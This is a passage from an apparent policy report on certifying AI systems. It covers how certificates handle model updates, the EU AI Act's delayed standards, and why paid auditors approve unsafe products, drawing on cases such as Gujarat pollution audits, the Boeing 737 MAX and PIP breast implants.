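The EU's AI Act similarly requires no new assessment for changes the developer planned for at the initial assessment. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how precisely the developer must define these changes. The European Commission has also proposed adding change control plans to medical device law. Freyer and colleagues welcome the proposal but object that such plans cover only changes a manufacturer can foresee. The plans do not suit a system that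 learns continuously or consults databases that other people update.

The software firm behind the triage assistant would soon reach that limit. It could plan to retrain its own parts of the product, but it could not describe a base model that another company had not built yet.

### Vehicles: a certified update process

Under UN Regulation 156, which a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted in 2020, a vehicle authority first certifies the manufacturer's process for handling software updates, then approves individual types of vehicle. The EU and Japan are among those that apply the regulation.

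To get the certificate, the manufacturer must show that it records which software each type of vehicle uses, protects updates from tampering and identifies the vehicles that should receive them. It must also have a procedure for judging whether an update affects anything the authority has approved, such as braking or steering. The certificate lasts at most three years. If a wireless update fails, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

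The manufacturer applies its own procedure to each later update. If the update doesn't affect any approved feature, the manufacturer can release it and keep a record. Otherwise, the manufacturer must ask the authority to extend the approval or issue a new one. Inspectors can use the approved software's identification numbers to check that a car has the right version.

This would let an AI company fix a security hole in hours, but it relies on the company to judge what each update affects. Car engineers can often tell whether a new music program is connected to the brakes. The effects of retraining a language model are much harder to trace, because training it to reply more politely could also change how it ranks chest pain. A certified process for AI would need to require safety tests after every change to the model, however harmless it seemed.

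### Certificates that lapse

Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's findings lapse when the assumptions behind them fail. Each certificate would state its conditions, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system. It would also define which changes are large enough to need a new review. The developer would keep a current record of these conditions and warn the auditor about planned changes. If a condition failed, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed the change.

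The checks would run on different schedules. Auditors might examine matters that change slowly, such as management and safety culture, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Software would continuously monitor the model's behaviour, settings and patterns of use, and alert people when any of these moved outside the certified limits. An oversight body could publish the current status of each company's audits online.

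Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change in an AI model's capabilities should trigger a new review. If the threshold is too low, certificates will lapse so often that customers ignore the warnings. If it is too high, a series of small updates could add up to a different product without triggering a review, a problem Common Criteria's rules anticipate.

AIUC-1, the certificate for AI agents, relies more on scheduled retesting, with outsiders repeating several tests at least every three months. If a fault appears at a random time and the next test is certain to find it, customers will be exposed to it for about six weeks on average and three months at worst. A supplier that updates its agent every week could release about a dozen versions between tests.

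Continuous monitoring should find common faults sooner, but rare ones can stay hidden for months. Suppose the triage assistant misses one in ten heart attacks without chest pain, and an update raises this to three in ten. A hospital that sees ten such patients a month should then expect three misses instead of one. But even with the old version, three or more misses would happen in about 7% of months, so one such month would be weak evidence of a change. Six or more misses among 20 patients over two months would happen only about 1% of the time with the old version. If 100 similar hospitals pooled their records, they would see 1,000 such patients a month and could detect the problem within days of learning the diagnoses.

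Ordinary incident reports are a poor substitute for this kind of monitoring. *AEGIS*, a proposal for overseeing medical AI after it goes on sale, notes that the FDA's database of harmful events cannot capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because manufacturers do not have to report it.

### A new model, a new tool and new users

Suppose the certified triage assistant changes three times in one year. The software firm replaces the assistant's base model with a newer one and adds a tool that books heart tests. The hospital then puts the assistant on its website, where patients use it without a nurse. Common Criteria covers only security and Regulation 156 covers only vehicles, but their rules can apply to the assistant by analogy.

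| Mechanism | New base model | Tool that books tests | Patients as users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | Needs re-evaluation, unless the certificate treats the model as outside the product | Needs re-evaluation if it changes the product's claimed functions | May pass as minor if the claimed functions stay the same |
| FDA change control plan | Needs a new review, unless the plan specified this replacement and how to test it | Falls outside the plan unless listed there | Needs a new review if it changes the intended use, as it probably would |
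| Certified update process | Goes to the authority, because it affects how the assistant ranks patients | Passes if the firm finds no effect on approved features | Passes unnoticed, because no software has changed |
| Certificate that lapses | Suspended until a review | Suspended if the certificate lists the permitted tools | Suspended if the certificate names the users and someone notices the new ones |
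| Quarterly retest alone | Passes until the next test | Passes until the next test | Passes until someone tells the testers |

Under Common Criteria, whether replacing an AI system's base model counts as a minor change depends on where the certificate draws the product's boundary. The scheme usually treats a change to outside software as minor if the software's connection to the certified product stays the same. A firm that described the base model as outside software could therefore argue that replacing it was minor, even though the model determines every answer. An AI certifier should require the boundary to include the base model.

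The change of users is the easiest to miss because the hospital can make it without telling the software firm. Patients may describe symptoms more vaguely than nurses do, and no nurse will be there to question a low priority. The purchase contract should therefore require the hospital to report new kinds of users, and the certifier should be able to check this in the assistant's logs.

Most of these safeguards also depend on the software firm knowing that its base model has changed. The firm could insist on a fixed version of the model, or run the same few hundred cases every night and investigate if the answers changed. A sensible certifier would approve routine retraining in advance, but have the certificate lapse if the firm changed the base model or gave the assistant a new tool.

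### When the standard falls behind

A product can become unsafe without changing, because attackers develop new methods. Common Criteria has a separate procedure for this called re-assessment, in which the laboratory that did the original evaluation tests the same product against newer attacks. If the product passes and the certificate holder agrees to publish the report, the authority extends the certificate. If the product fails and the holder keeps the report private, the authority archives the certificate. If it fails and the holder publishes the report, the certificate stays valid for its original term, but the public can see the lower level of protection.

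Re-assessment happens when the certificate holder asks for it, and a company that suspects its product would fail has little reason to request it. Re-assessment also leaves the original security claims unchanged. If those claims no longer cover the main danger, somebody has to revise the standard.

How soon a standard needs revising depends on how it is written. A detailed standard might require the software firm to test every version of the assistant on at least 50 cases of heart attack without chest pain. An outcome-based standard might require the assistant to recognise 95% of all heart attacks, and let the firm decide how to achieve and prove that rate.

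The detailed rule is more predictable. The firm can work out the cost before it starts, and two certifiers should reach the same conclusion. But the rule does not cover a fault its drafters did not foresee, and the firm may stop at 50 cases even if it has reason to test more. The outcome-based rule can still apply to a new type of model, but the firm may not know what evidence will satisfy its certifier. Many important outcomes are also hard to express as a number. The AI Act, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

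An outcome-based rule can require the right outcome and still fail if nobody reliably tests for it. In the early 1990s, New Zealand adopted a building code that required walls to keep out water but gave builders more freedom in how to do it. Officials accepted new wall systems that nobody had reliably tested, and tens of thousands of homes leaked.

Across many sectors, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit found a tension between robustness and flexibility, and it concluded that certification needs both. One way is to set outcomes in law and put the details in standards that are easier to revise. The EU chose this approach for high-risk AI, but the standards came late.

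### The EU's late standards

In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the AI Act's standards by April 2025, according to a timeline from the Council of the EU. The Commission later moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the Act's main high-risk duties were due to begin. Companies would have had no time to study the finished standards before they had to comply.

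CEN and CENELEC then changed their procedure so that a draft with enough support at the consultation stage could skip the final vote (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The committee would leave any comments for the next version and begin preparing it immediately after publication. The two bodies called the change exceptional and temporary. Companies get a standard sooner, but they know that a revision will follow.

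Even this was not fast enough, and on 24 July 2026, nine days before the high-risk duties were due to begin, the EU postponed them by publishing *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The regulation gives late standards as one reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities and arrangements for assessment. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the duties for the Act's own list of high-risk uses now begin on 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028. The triage assistant could fall into both groups, so the software firm would be wise to plan for the earlier date.

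CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard for the Act, EN 18286 on quality management, on 12 July 2026. The European Commission reviews each standard before listing it, according to its *General FAQ*. EN 18286 took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A developer that follows the standard now has a presumption of conformity for its management system, but not for its product's accuracy.

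Other standards are further behind. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was still a consultation draft in May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity, is due to be published on 12 January 2027, according to its catalogue entry. If the Commission lists that standard as quickly as it listed EN 18286, companies will have less than eight months to use it before the December deadline.

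Companies that don't sit on the standards committees also find it hard to anticipate new standards. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

Postponing the duties was reasonable, since companies would otherwise have had to guess what counted as compliance. But patients and job applicants must wait longer for the Act's protection. Companies that spent money to be ready by August 2026 also gained little from it, while those that bet on a delay saved money and may do the same again before December 2027.

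The July law lets the Commission limit some of the AI Act's requirements for medical devices where medical device law already gives equal protection. Freyer and colleagues note that the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the detailed rules, so manufacturers may not know exactly which duties apply until a year before those duties begin.

### The cost of revising standards faster

Revising a standard more often keeps it closer to the technology, but makes it harder for companies to know which rules they will have to meet. A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose a software firm needs *D* months to build a product and get it certified, and the standard changes every *T* months, without notice. If the firm starts at a random time and *D* is shorter than *T*, the chance that the rules change before it finishes is:

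*D ÷ T*

If the standards body publishes each revision *N* months before it takes effect, the firm can plan for any revision already published when it starts. A surprise is then possible only if the body publishes a revision after the firm starts and the revision takes effect before it finishes. As long as *N* is shorter than *D*, the chance falls to:

*(D − N) ÷ T*

The table assumes a project of 18 months.

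| How often the standard changes | Notice | Chance of a surprise | Average age of the rules in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 5 years | None | 30% | 30 months |
| Every 2 years | None | 75% | 12 months |
| Every year | None | 100% | 6 months |
| Every 2 years | 12 months | 25% | 24 months |

Revising the rules every two years instead of every five makes them 18 months newer on average, but more than doubles the chance of a surprise. With a year's notice, the two-year cycle is more predictable than the five-year one, and its rules are still slightly newer. Real revisions vary in size, and a company that follows the committee's work may anticipate them. But a notice period clearly helps, and the standards body has to do little more than wait.

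Version numbers help customers as well as developers. A certificate should identify the version of the product and the edition of the standard, which is given by the year in "EN 18286:2026". A hospital could then tell whether two assistants with the same certificate had passed the same tests. The FDA similarly records the title and version number of each change control plan in the letter that authorises the device.

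Transition rules determine which edition of a standard applies to evaluations already under way. When a new edition of Common Criteria came out in November 2022, developers could still start evaluations under the old one until the end of June 2024. ISO/IEC (2022) also published guidance on moving from the old edition to the new one. Companies halfway through an evaluation did not have to start again, and developers knew when the old edition would close to new products.

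A transition rule can also protect old products for too long. According to Modulos, a company that sells AI governance software, the EU's July law exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates until their design changes significantly. Systems that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A private hospital could therefore keep using an old triage assistant indefinitely, and its developer would have a reason to avoid improvements large enough to end the exemption. A final compliance date for every system, like the one for systems public authorities use, would remove that incentive.

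Some discoveries require new tests sooner than the usual notice period allows. If attackers learn how to make the assistant rank any patient as urgent, a certifier should not have to accept the old tests for another year. The standard could let certifiers add a test at short notice, provided that it checks an outcome the standard already requires. Developers might get 30 days to pass it, or less if patients were in immediate danger, before the certifier suspended the certificate.

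## Why do certifiers approve unsafe products, and what prevents it?

A certifier that suspends a client's certificate may lose the client. The software firm behind the triage assistant would choose and pay its own certifier, and could hire another one next year. Firms with weak products would learn which certifiers were strict and avoid them. Patients would benefit from a strict certifier, but they have no say in the choice and will probably never know who the certifier is.

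Certifiers can also approve unsafe products because they check the wrong thing, believe forged documents or never hear about a late design change. These problems have little to do with money, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, many of its most polluting plants have had to hire outside auditors, who measure pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. The regulator recertified each audit team every two years and could decertify auditors for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant (the most common kind) cost about 40,000. At those prices, some auditors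 probably skipped some measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half of the plants at random and made four changes for them:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
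- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year, which covered the cost of doing the work properly.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

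The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, engineers repeated readings at some of these plants too, without telling the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of the plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where a plant would pass without looking suspiciously clean.

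Across all pollutants, about 29% of the readings in ordinary audits falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system reduced this by 80%, to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors joining the experiment cannot explain the improvement.

About six months after the last audits, pollution at the plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants and from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. This pattern fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

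The experiment introduced all four changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. There is some evidence that paying for accuracy helped. Reported pollution fell throughout the first year, then jumped when the bonuses began. The regulator's willingness to punish plants probably mattered too. In the year before the experiment, the regulator cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. Honest audits of AI developers would have less effect if nobody acted on them.

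### Factory audits

In 2012 a fire at a factory in Pakistan killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows. Auditors had certified the factory's working conditions weeks earlier. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) cite this case in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* to motivate their study of what affects the number of problems auditors report. They analysed nearly 17,000 audits of nearly 6,000 factories in 66 countries, all carried out by one large auditing company to check whether suppliers followed multinational brands' rules on working conditions. Auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

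| Circumstance | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid for the audit, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| One of the auditors had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The team had both men and women, instead of only men | 7% more |
| The team's best-trained member had taken seven more courses | About one more |
| The audit was unannounced | 0.2 more, which could be chance |

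Short and colleagues measured how strict auditors were rather than how accurate, because nobody knows how many violations each factory had. They compared audits of the same factory and accounted for the number of earlier audits, since factories tend to fix problems over time. The auditing company assigned its staff mainly by language and availability, which makes the findings about auditors more convincing. The finding about payment is weaker because who paid was not assigned at random.

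An 8% difference is small compared with the change in Gujarat. The two studies measured different things, but the comparison suggests that changing who pays may achieve little unless somebody also checks the auditors' work. The choice of auditor also matters, because a returning auditor may have become friendly with the managers, or may look again for the problems found last time and miss new ones. Harvard Business School's later summary of Short and Toffel's research recommends unannounced audits by auditors new to the factory.

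### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes, both nearly new, crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing had designed MCAS to act on one sensor's readings, although the plane carried two.

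The FAA allows some Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, to confirm on its behalf that designs meet its rules. Negroni's *Investigation Shows Early Deception by Boeing on 737 Max* describes charts from the Department of Transportation's inspector general. They show that Boeing's share of the plan for certifying the 737 Max's design rose from a third to nearly 90% in three years, leaving those tasks without an independent certifier.

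During development, Boeing greatly increased how far the MCAS software could lower the plane's nose, but it did not send certification documents about the change to the FAA, according to the inspector general's findings (AIN, 2020). The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who approved the level of pilot training said they did not. In *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight*, Gates (2021) writes that the inspector general's final report describes failures that led the FAA to miss the software's flaws during certification in 2015 and 2016.

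The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, written by the committee's Democratic staff, describes other information that Boeing's representatives had and the FAA apparently did not:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Four authorised representatives knew about the test, and the investigators found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA.
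- In 2013 a representative agreed with a decision not to emphasise MCAS as a new function, because Boeing feared higher costs and more demanding certification and training.
- In 2016 a representative asked other Boeing staff what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly or received faulty sensor data, but did not take these concerns to the FAA. Both things happened in the crashes.

The representatives' position made it hard for them to speak up. In a survey Boeing conducted in 2016, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

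The committee's staff acknowledged that some of these failures to report broke no rule. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General likewise concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The rules therefore needed to require Boeing to report such changes and test results, whether or not its staff thought them important, because stricter enforcement of the existing rules would not have been enough.

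When the FAA reviewed the redesigned plane in 2020, it decided for itself whether the design changes complied instead of delegating those decisions to Boeing, according to HSToday. An AI auditor who sees only the test results that a developer chooses to share is in much the same position as the FAA in 2017. The auditor could ask for a complete list of tests, including abandoned ones, and speak privately to the engineers who ran them.

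### PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received PIP implants before they came off the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit*. PIP could sell the implants in Europe because TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier acting as its notified body, had approved its quality system.

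TÜV Rheinland checked PIP's procedures but did not test the finished implants. In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case*, TÜV Rheinland maintains that the regulations required only this, and that PIP systematically concealed its use of materials other than the approved gel. French courts did convict PIP's managers of defrauding TÜV Rheinland. But the certifier could have spotted the problem without opening an implant if it had compared PIP's purchases with its sales, because PIP had bought far too little of the approved gel to fill all the implants it sold.

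PIP went out of business, and patients sued the certifier. One patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, lost her case in a German court in 2013 and then lost her first appeal. Germany's highest civil court then asked the European Court of Justice what notified bodies had to do, as the law firm CMS explains. The European court answered in 2017 that they had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But once they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to meet their obligations. The court said that national law determines when a certifier that fails in these duties must compensate patients. Taylor Wessing (2017) asked whether this had created more uncertainty, since national courts apply different rules. Schmitt's claim finally failed in Germany later that year.

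French courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. A commercial court in Toulon ordered it to pay about $3,300 to each of some 1,700 women, but an appeal court reversed the decision. France's highest court overturned the appeal ruling in October 2018. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court* (2019) explains that the certifier's side had reported checking PIP's records of raw materials, so the court held that it should have investigated further. In May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent. TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021) emphasises that the court also dismissed claims over implants that women had received before September 2006.

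More than a decade after the fraud came to light, a patient's right to compensation thus depended on where she sued and when she had received her implants, which made accountability unpredictable. The EU has since clarified certifiers' duties. Its 2017 medical device regulation requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of their products. A fraud could still continue for years between visits, but manufacturers can no longer prepare for every visit.

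### Delve's security reports

Delve is an American start-up whose software helped companies get SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates quickly. In March 2026, an anonymous account accused it of producing fake evidence and writing auditors' conclusions, which audit firms then approved without real checks (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026). Cyber Matters' *The Delve Reckoning* reports that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were almost identical, down to the grammatical mistakes, and that all 259 type 2 reports recorded no security incidents. Delve disputes the accusations and attributes the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. No court or regulator has confirmed the accusations.

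The evidence varies in strength. Identical wording, even with identical grammatical mistakes, could come from a template, so it does not prove that nobody did the work. The absence of incidents is suspicious only if such companies normally have incidents serious enough to report. If each of the 259 had a 5% chance of one, the chance of no incidents would be 0.95²⁵⁹, or less than one in 500,000. With a 1% chance, it would be about 7%. The most damaging allegation is that auditors' conclusions existed before clients had submitted descriptions of their companies, which the use of templates would not explain.

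Several clients, including the AI companies Lovable and Wispr Flow, announced that they were moving to competitors. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may themselves face liability. A hospital that received one of these reports would have had little chance of noticing anything wrong, because the copying is visible only when someone compares many reports. Few people can do this because SOC 2 reports are confidential. An accreditor or regulator with access to every report could search for copied passages in an afternoon.

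### When can an injured person sue a certifier?

American courts have sometimes allowed injured people to sue a certifier despite having no contract with it. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corp.* (1967), a man injured by an exploding fire extinguisher sued Underwriters Laboratories (UL) for approving its design. A federal court in Delaware refused UL's request to end the case before trial, reasoning that someone who agrees to check a product for its manufacturer may also owe a duty of care to the people the product could hurt.

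In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), Zayda Hanberry sued the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, a magazine that gave its seal to products it advertised. She had bought shoes with the seal, slipped on her vinyl kitchen floor and been badly hurt. She claimed that the publisher had tested the shoes carelessly or not at all. A California appeal court allowed her to sue for negligent misrepresentation, since the publisher had encouraged shoppers to rely on its seal and profited when they did. But it rejected her claim that the publisher should be liable even if it had been careful, because the seal implied that someone had examined samples and found the design satisfactory, not that every pair was free of defects.

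Both rulings allowed the claims to proceed without making the certifier pay. They suggest that if the patient in the hospital case sued the triage assistant's certifier in the United States, he would have to prove that the certifier had been careless and that a careful check would have prevented his injury. Under a rule that many states follow, he would also have to show that the carelessness increased the danger, that the certifier had taken over a safety duty the software firm owed him, or that he or the firm had relied on the certifier's work. He had never seen the certificate, but the firm might have cancelled its own tests because of it.

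The patient's case against the certifier would depend heavily on the wording of the certificate. If the certifier had promised to test the assistant on heart attacks without chest pain and then skipped the test, the patient would have a good case. If the certifier had certified only the firm's management system, it could reply that it had never claimed to know whether the assistant worked.

The prospect of liability claims gives certifiers a financial reason to be careful, much as insuring boilers did for the company that inspected them. But it might also lead them to narrow a certificate's scope, add disclaimers or refuse to assess medical products at all. A small certifier might go bankrupt after one large damages award, so its clients and their customers should check that it has enough insurance. The EU's AI Act requires notified bodies to have liability insurance, unless the state accepts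 liability or carries out the assessment itself.

### Random assignment and pooled fees

Random assignment prevents a client from choosing a lenient certifier or dismissing a strict one. Pooled fees let the certifier get paid without depending on the client's goodwill. The two work best together. If clients still chose their certifiers, a central fund would merely pay whichever certifier the client expected to be lenient. If an assigned certifier had to negotiate its fee with the client, it could offer a favorable report in return for more money.

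Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors to plants across the state in March 2015. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff can influence the choice. A permanent system may work less well than a two-year experiment, because plants and auditors have longer to find ways around it.

Random assignment would be harder for frontier AI because few outside groups can assess whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, whereas any competent team can measure smoke. A public body could choose an auditor for each task by lot from the qualified teams without a conflict of interest. It would also have to protect developers' secrets, since a developer could no longer refuse an auditor it did not trust. If only two teams were qualified, both would expect to audit the same few developers repeatedly, but neither would have to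 please a developer to get its next job.

### Repeat checks

Repeat checks work against careless auditors as well as dishonest ones. To see how often they need to happen, suppose a certifier would lose $200,000 in future profits by refusing an unsafe product, because the client would leave. If a second team finds that the certifier wrongly approved the product, the certifier loses its accreditation and $2 million in profits from other clients. Being strict pays when:

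*chance of a repeat check × chance that it finds the mistake × $2 million > $200,000*

Suppose 20% of certifications are checked again, as in Gujarat, and the second team always finds the mistake. Approving the product then carries an expected loss of $400,000, so the certifier does better to refuse it. If the second team finds only one mistake in four, the expected loss falls to $100,000 and approving the product is profitable again. AI tests often give uncertain results, so a programme of repeat checks would need either frequent checks or very good testers. It would also need rules for telling an honest disagreement from a false report.

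The team that repeats an audit must be independent of the team that did the original, and nobody should know in advance which audits will be repeated. The second team also needs access to the same version of the system, so developers must keep old versions available. Repeating the whole audit would be expensive, but the second team could repeat a few randomly chosen tests and interviews for much less.

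A repeat check will miss the same fault as the first if the standard requires auditors to examine only procedures. TÜV Rheinland could have sent another team to read PIP's quality manual and learned nothing about the silicone. Product tests and comparisons with purchase records would have been more useful.

### Rotation and cooling-off periods

Rotation periodically brings in auditors who do not know the client, and a cooling-off period makes people wait before moving between jobs at an auditor and its client. The factory audits provide modest support for rotation. In Gujarat, however, a three-year limit on auditing the same plant did not prevent widespread false reports, because each new auditor still had to please its client. New auditors also need time to learn how a complicated company works, and a frontier AI developer may be harder to understand than a textile plant. One compromise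 is to change the lead auditor regularly and keep some of the team.

There is less direct evidence for cooling-off periods, but an auditor who hopes to work for an AI developer next month will not want to offend it. American law bars an accounting firm from auditing a listed company for a year after one of the audit team takes a senior financial post there. A similar rule should cover people who leave the regulator. Between 2015 and 2017, the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits its regulator planned to inspect, after hiring some of the regulator's staff. KPMG employees then revised the paperwork for some of those audits. The firm paid $50 million in 2019 to settle charges over this and other misconduct. A delay would make such inside information less useful, because the inspections would be over before the new employee arrived.

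### Accreditation and inspection of auditors

Accreditation can keep out certifiers that lack the skills or equipment for the work, but it does less about incentives. Gujarat's regulator had certified the auditors who submitted false readings, and TÜV Rheinland was an officially designated notified body. An accreditor that mainly reviews a certifier's documents can make the same mistake as a certifier that reviews only its clients' procedures.

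The United States went further for accountants after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees. The board registers the auditors of listed companies and can fine or ban them. It inspects the work of the largest firms every year and of most others at least every three years. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through compulsory fees, so it does not have to win clients, although the accounting firms it inspects still do.

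In 46% of the audits the board reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support at least part of its opinion. The figure fell to 39% in 2024. These rates do not represent all audits, because inspectors concentrate on risky ones, and the decline does not prove that inspection caused it. Better evidence on the effect of inspection comes from foreign companies listed in the United States, because some countries refused to admit the board's inspectors. The accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux found that auditors in countries that admitted them were more likely to report serious weaknesses in clients' controls and doubts about whether a client would survive. This is consistent with the possibility of inspection making auditors stricter, though the countries may also differ in other ways.

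The PCAOB's position has become less secure. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it and given its work to the SEC. The provision was dropped in the Senate, and the board still exists. But an inspector that politicians can threaten to abolish may hesitate to offend a powerful industry, and a similar board for AI auditors would face that risk from the start.

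### A clearinghouse for AI audits

Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh combine several of these remedies in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). They want Congress to create a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors against minimum standards and oversee their firms. Developers that joined would pay fees into a common system, and the clearinghouse, as a neutral intermediary, would assign an auditor to each audit. The fees would also help new auditing firms enter the market.

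The proposal would stop developers from choosing their own auditors, which was the central weakness that the Gujarat experiment exposed. But joining the clearinghouse would be voluntary, so a developer that disliked strict auditors could stay out. Gujarat's plants, by contrast, could lose their water and electricity if they submitted no audit. Congress could make membership compulsory for the largest developers, or federal agencies could refuse to buy models from those that did not join.

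The experiment also combined neutral assignment with repeat checks and bonuses for accuracy. The proposal's four main recommendations do not specify either of these, although federal oversight of the auditors could include both. Without them, an assigned auditor would have no reason to please the developer but could still save money by doing a superficial job. A new auditing firm that depended on the clearinghouse for all its work might also try to please the clearinghouse's managers, so those managers should have no stake in whether an audit is favorable.

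### What the 2026 laws adopt

Illinois and California have mostly adopted the weaker remedies. Their bans on fees that depend on an audit's result prohibit the most direct kind of bribe, but a developer that receives a critical report can still hire a different auditor for the next audit.

| Remedy | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | No | No |
| Pooled fees | No | No |
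| Repeat checks by a second team | Not required | Not required |
| Cooling-off period | No | No, but auditors may not accept a client's job offer during the audit |
| Accreditation | No | Registration for auditors, and state designation for IVOs |
| Inspection of auditors | No routine inspections | No routine inspections, but the state can remove auditors for misconduct |

The White House accord has no enforceable rules about who chooses or pays the outside assessor.

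Illinois could add repeat checks without changing who hires the auditor. Each year the state could pick one or two large developers at random and pay a second team to repeat part of their audits, using the fees developers already owe to cover the cost of administering the law. The state would need a new power to give that team the same access as the original auditor. Developers and auditors would not know which audits had been chosen until the original reports were finished.

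## Should AI certifiers be private, public or a mixture?

If Illinois paid a second team to repeat part of an audit, the state would take over some of the certifier's work. Supporters of independent assessment disagree about how much more of that work the state should do. Some want licensed private firms to compete for developers' business, while others want an agency that can block the release of a dangerous model. The American and British governments already test some models themselves. More than 200 researchers and evaluators want outsiders to work inside AI companies.

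Nobody has compared private, public and mixed certification on AI systems. Experience in other industries favours a mixture, in which private teams do much of the testing while a public body sets the goals, checks the testers and decides what happens to an unsafe model.

### Regulatory markets

In a regulatory market, the state decides what result it wants, and companies must buy supervision from a state-licensed private regulator. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes this arrangement for AI. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic.

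They want to fix two weaknesses in current policy. Legislators and officials struggle to turn broad aims into technical rules for a technology that changes quickly. Industry standards committees have the technical knowledge, but their members end up deciding questions of value, such as how much risk to accept in return for efficiency, and voters cannot remove them.

For triage assistants, a regulatory market might work like this:

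1. The government requires assistants to recognise at least 95% of heart attacks.
2. Private regulators apply for licences and show that their methods achieve this result.
3. The software firm chooses a licensed regulator and pays it.
4. The regulator writes detailed rules, monitors the assistant and penalises the firm if it breaks them.
5. The government audits the regulator's results and can withdraw its licence.

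Unlike a certifier, a private regulator would write rules and impose penalties. It could also invent better ways to supervise. Hadfield and Clark give the example of software that automatically samples a bank's transactions and checks how well the bank's AI performs. They expect competition to lead private regulators to invest in such tools, and doubt that governments would build them. A private regulator could also hold licences in several countries, so a developer might not need a different regulator in each.

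Firms might choose the most lenient regulator, as many of Gujarat's plants seem to have done with their auditors. To prevent this, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier version of the proposal, proposes that regulators keep their licences only if they achieve the outcomes the government requires. Regulators could then compete on price and convenience, but not by lowering standards.

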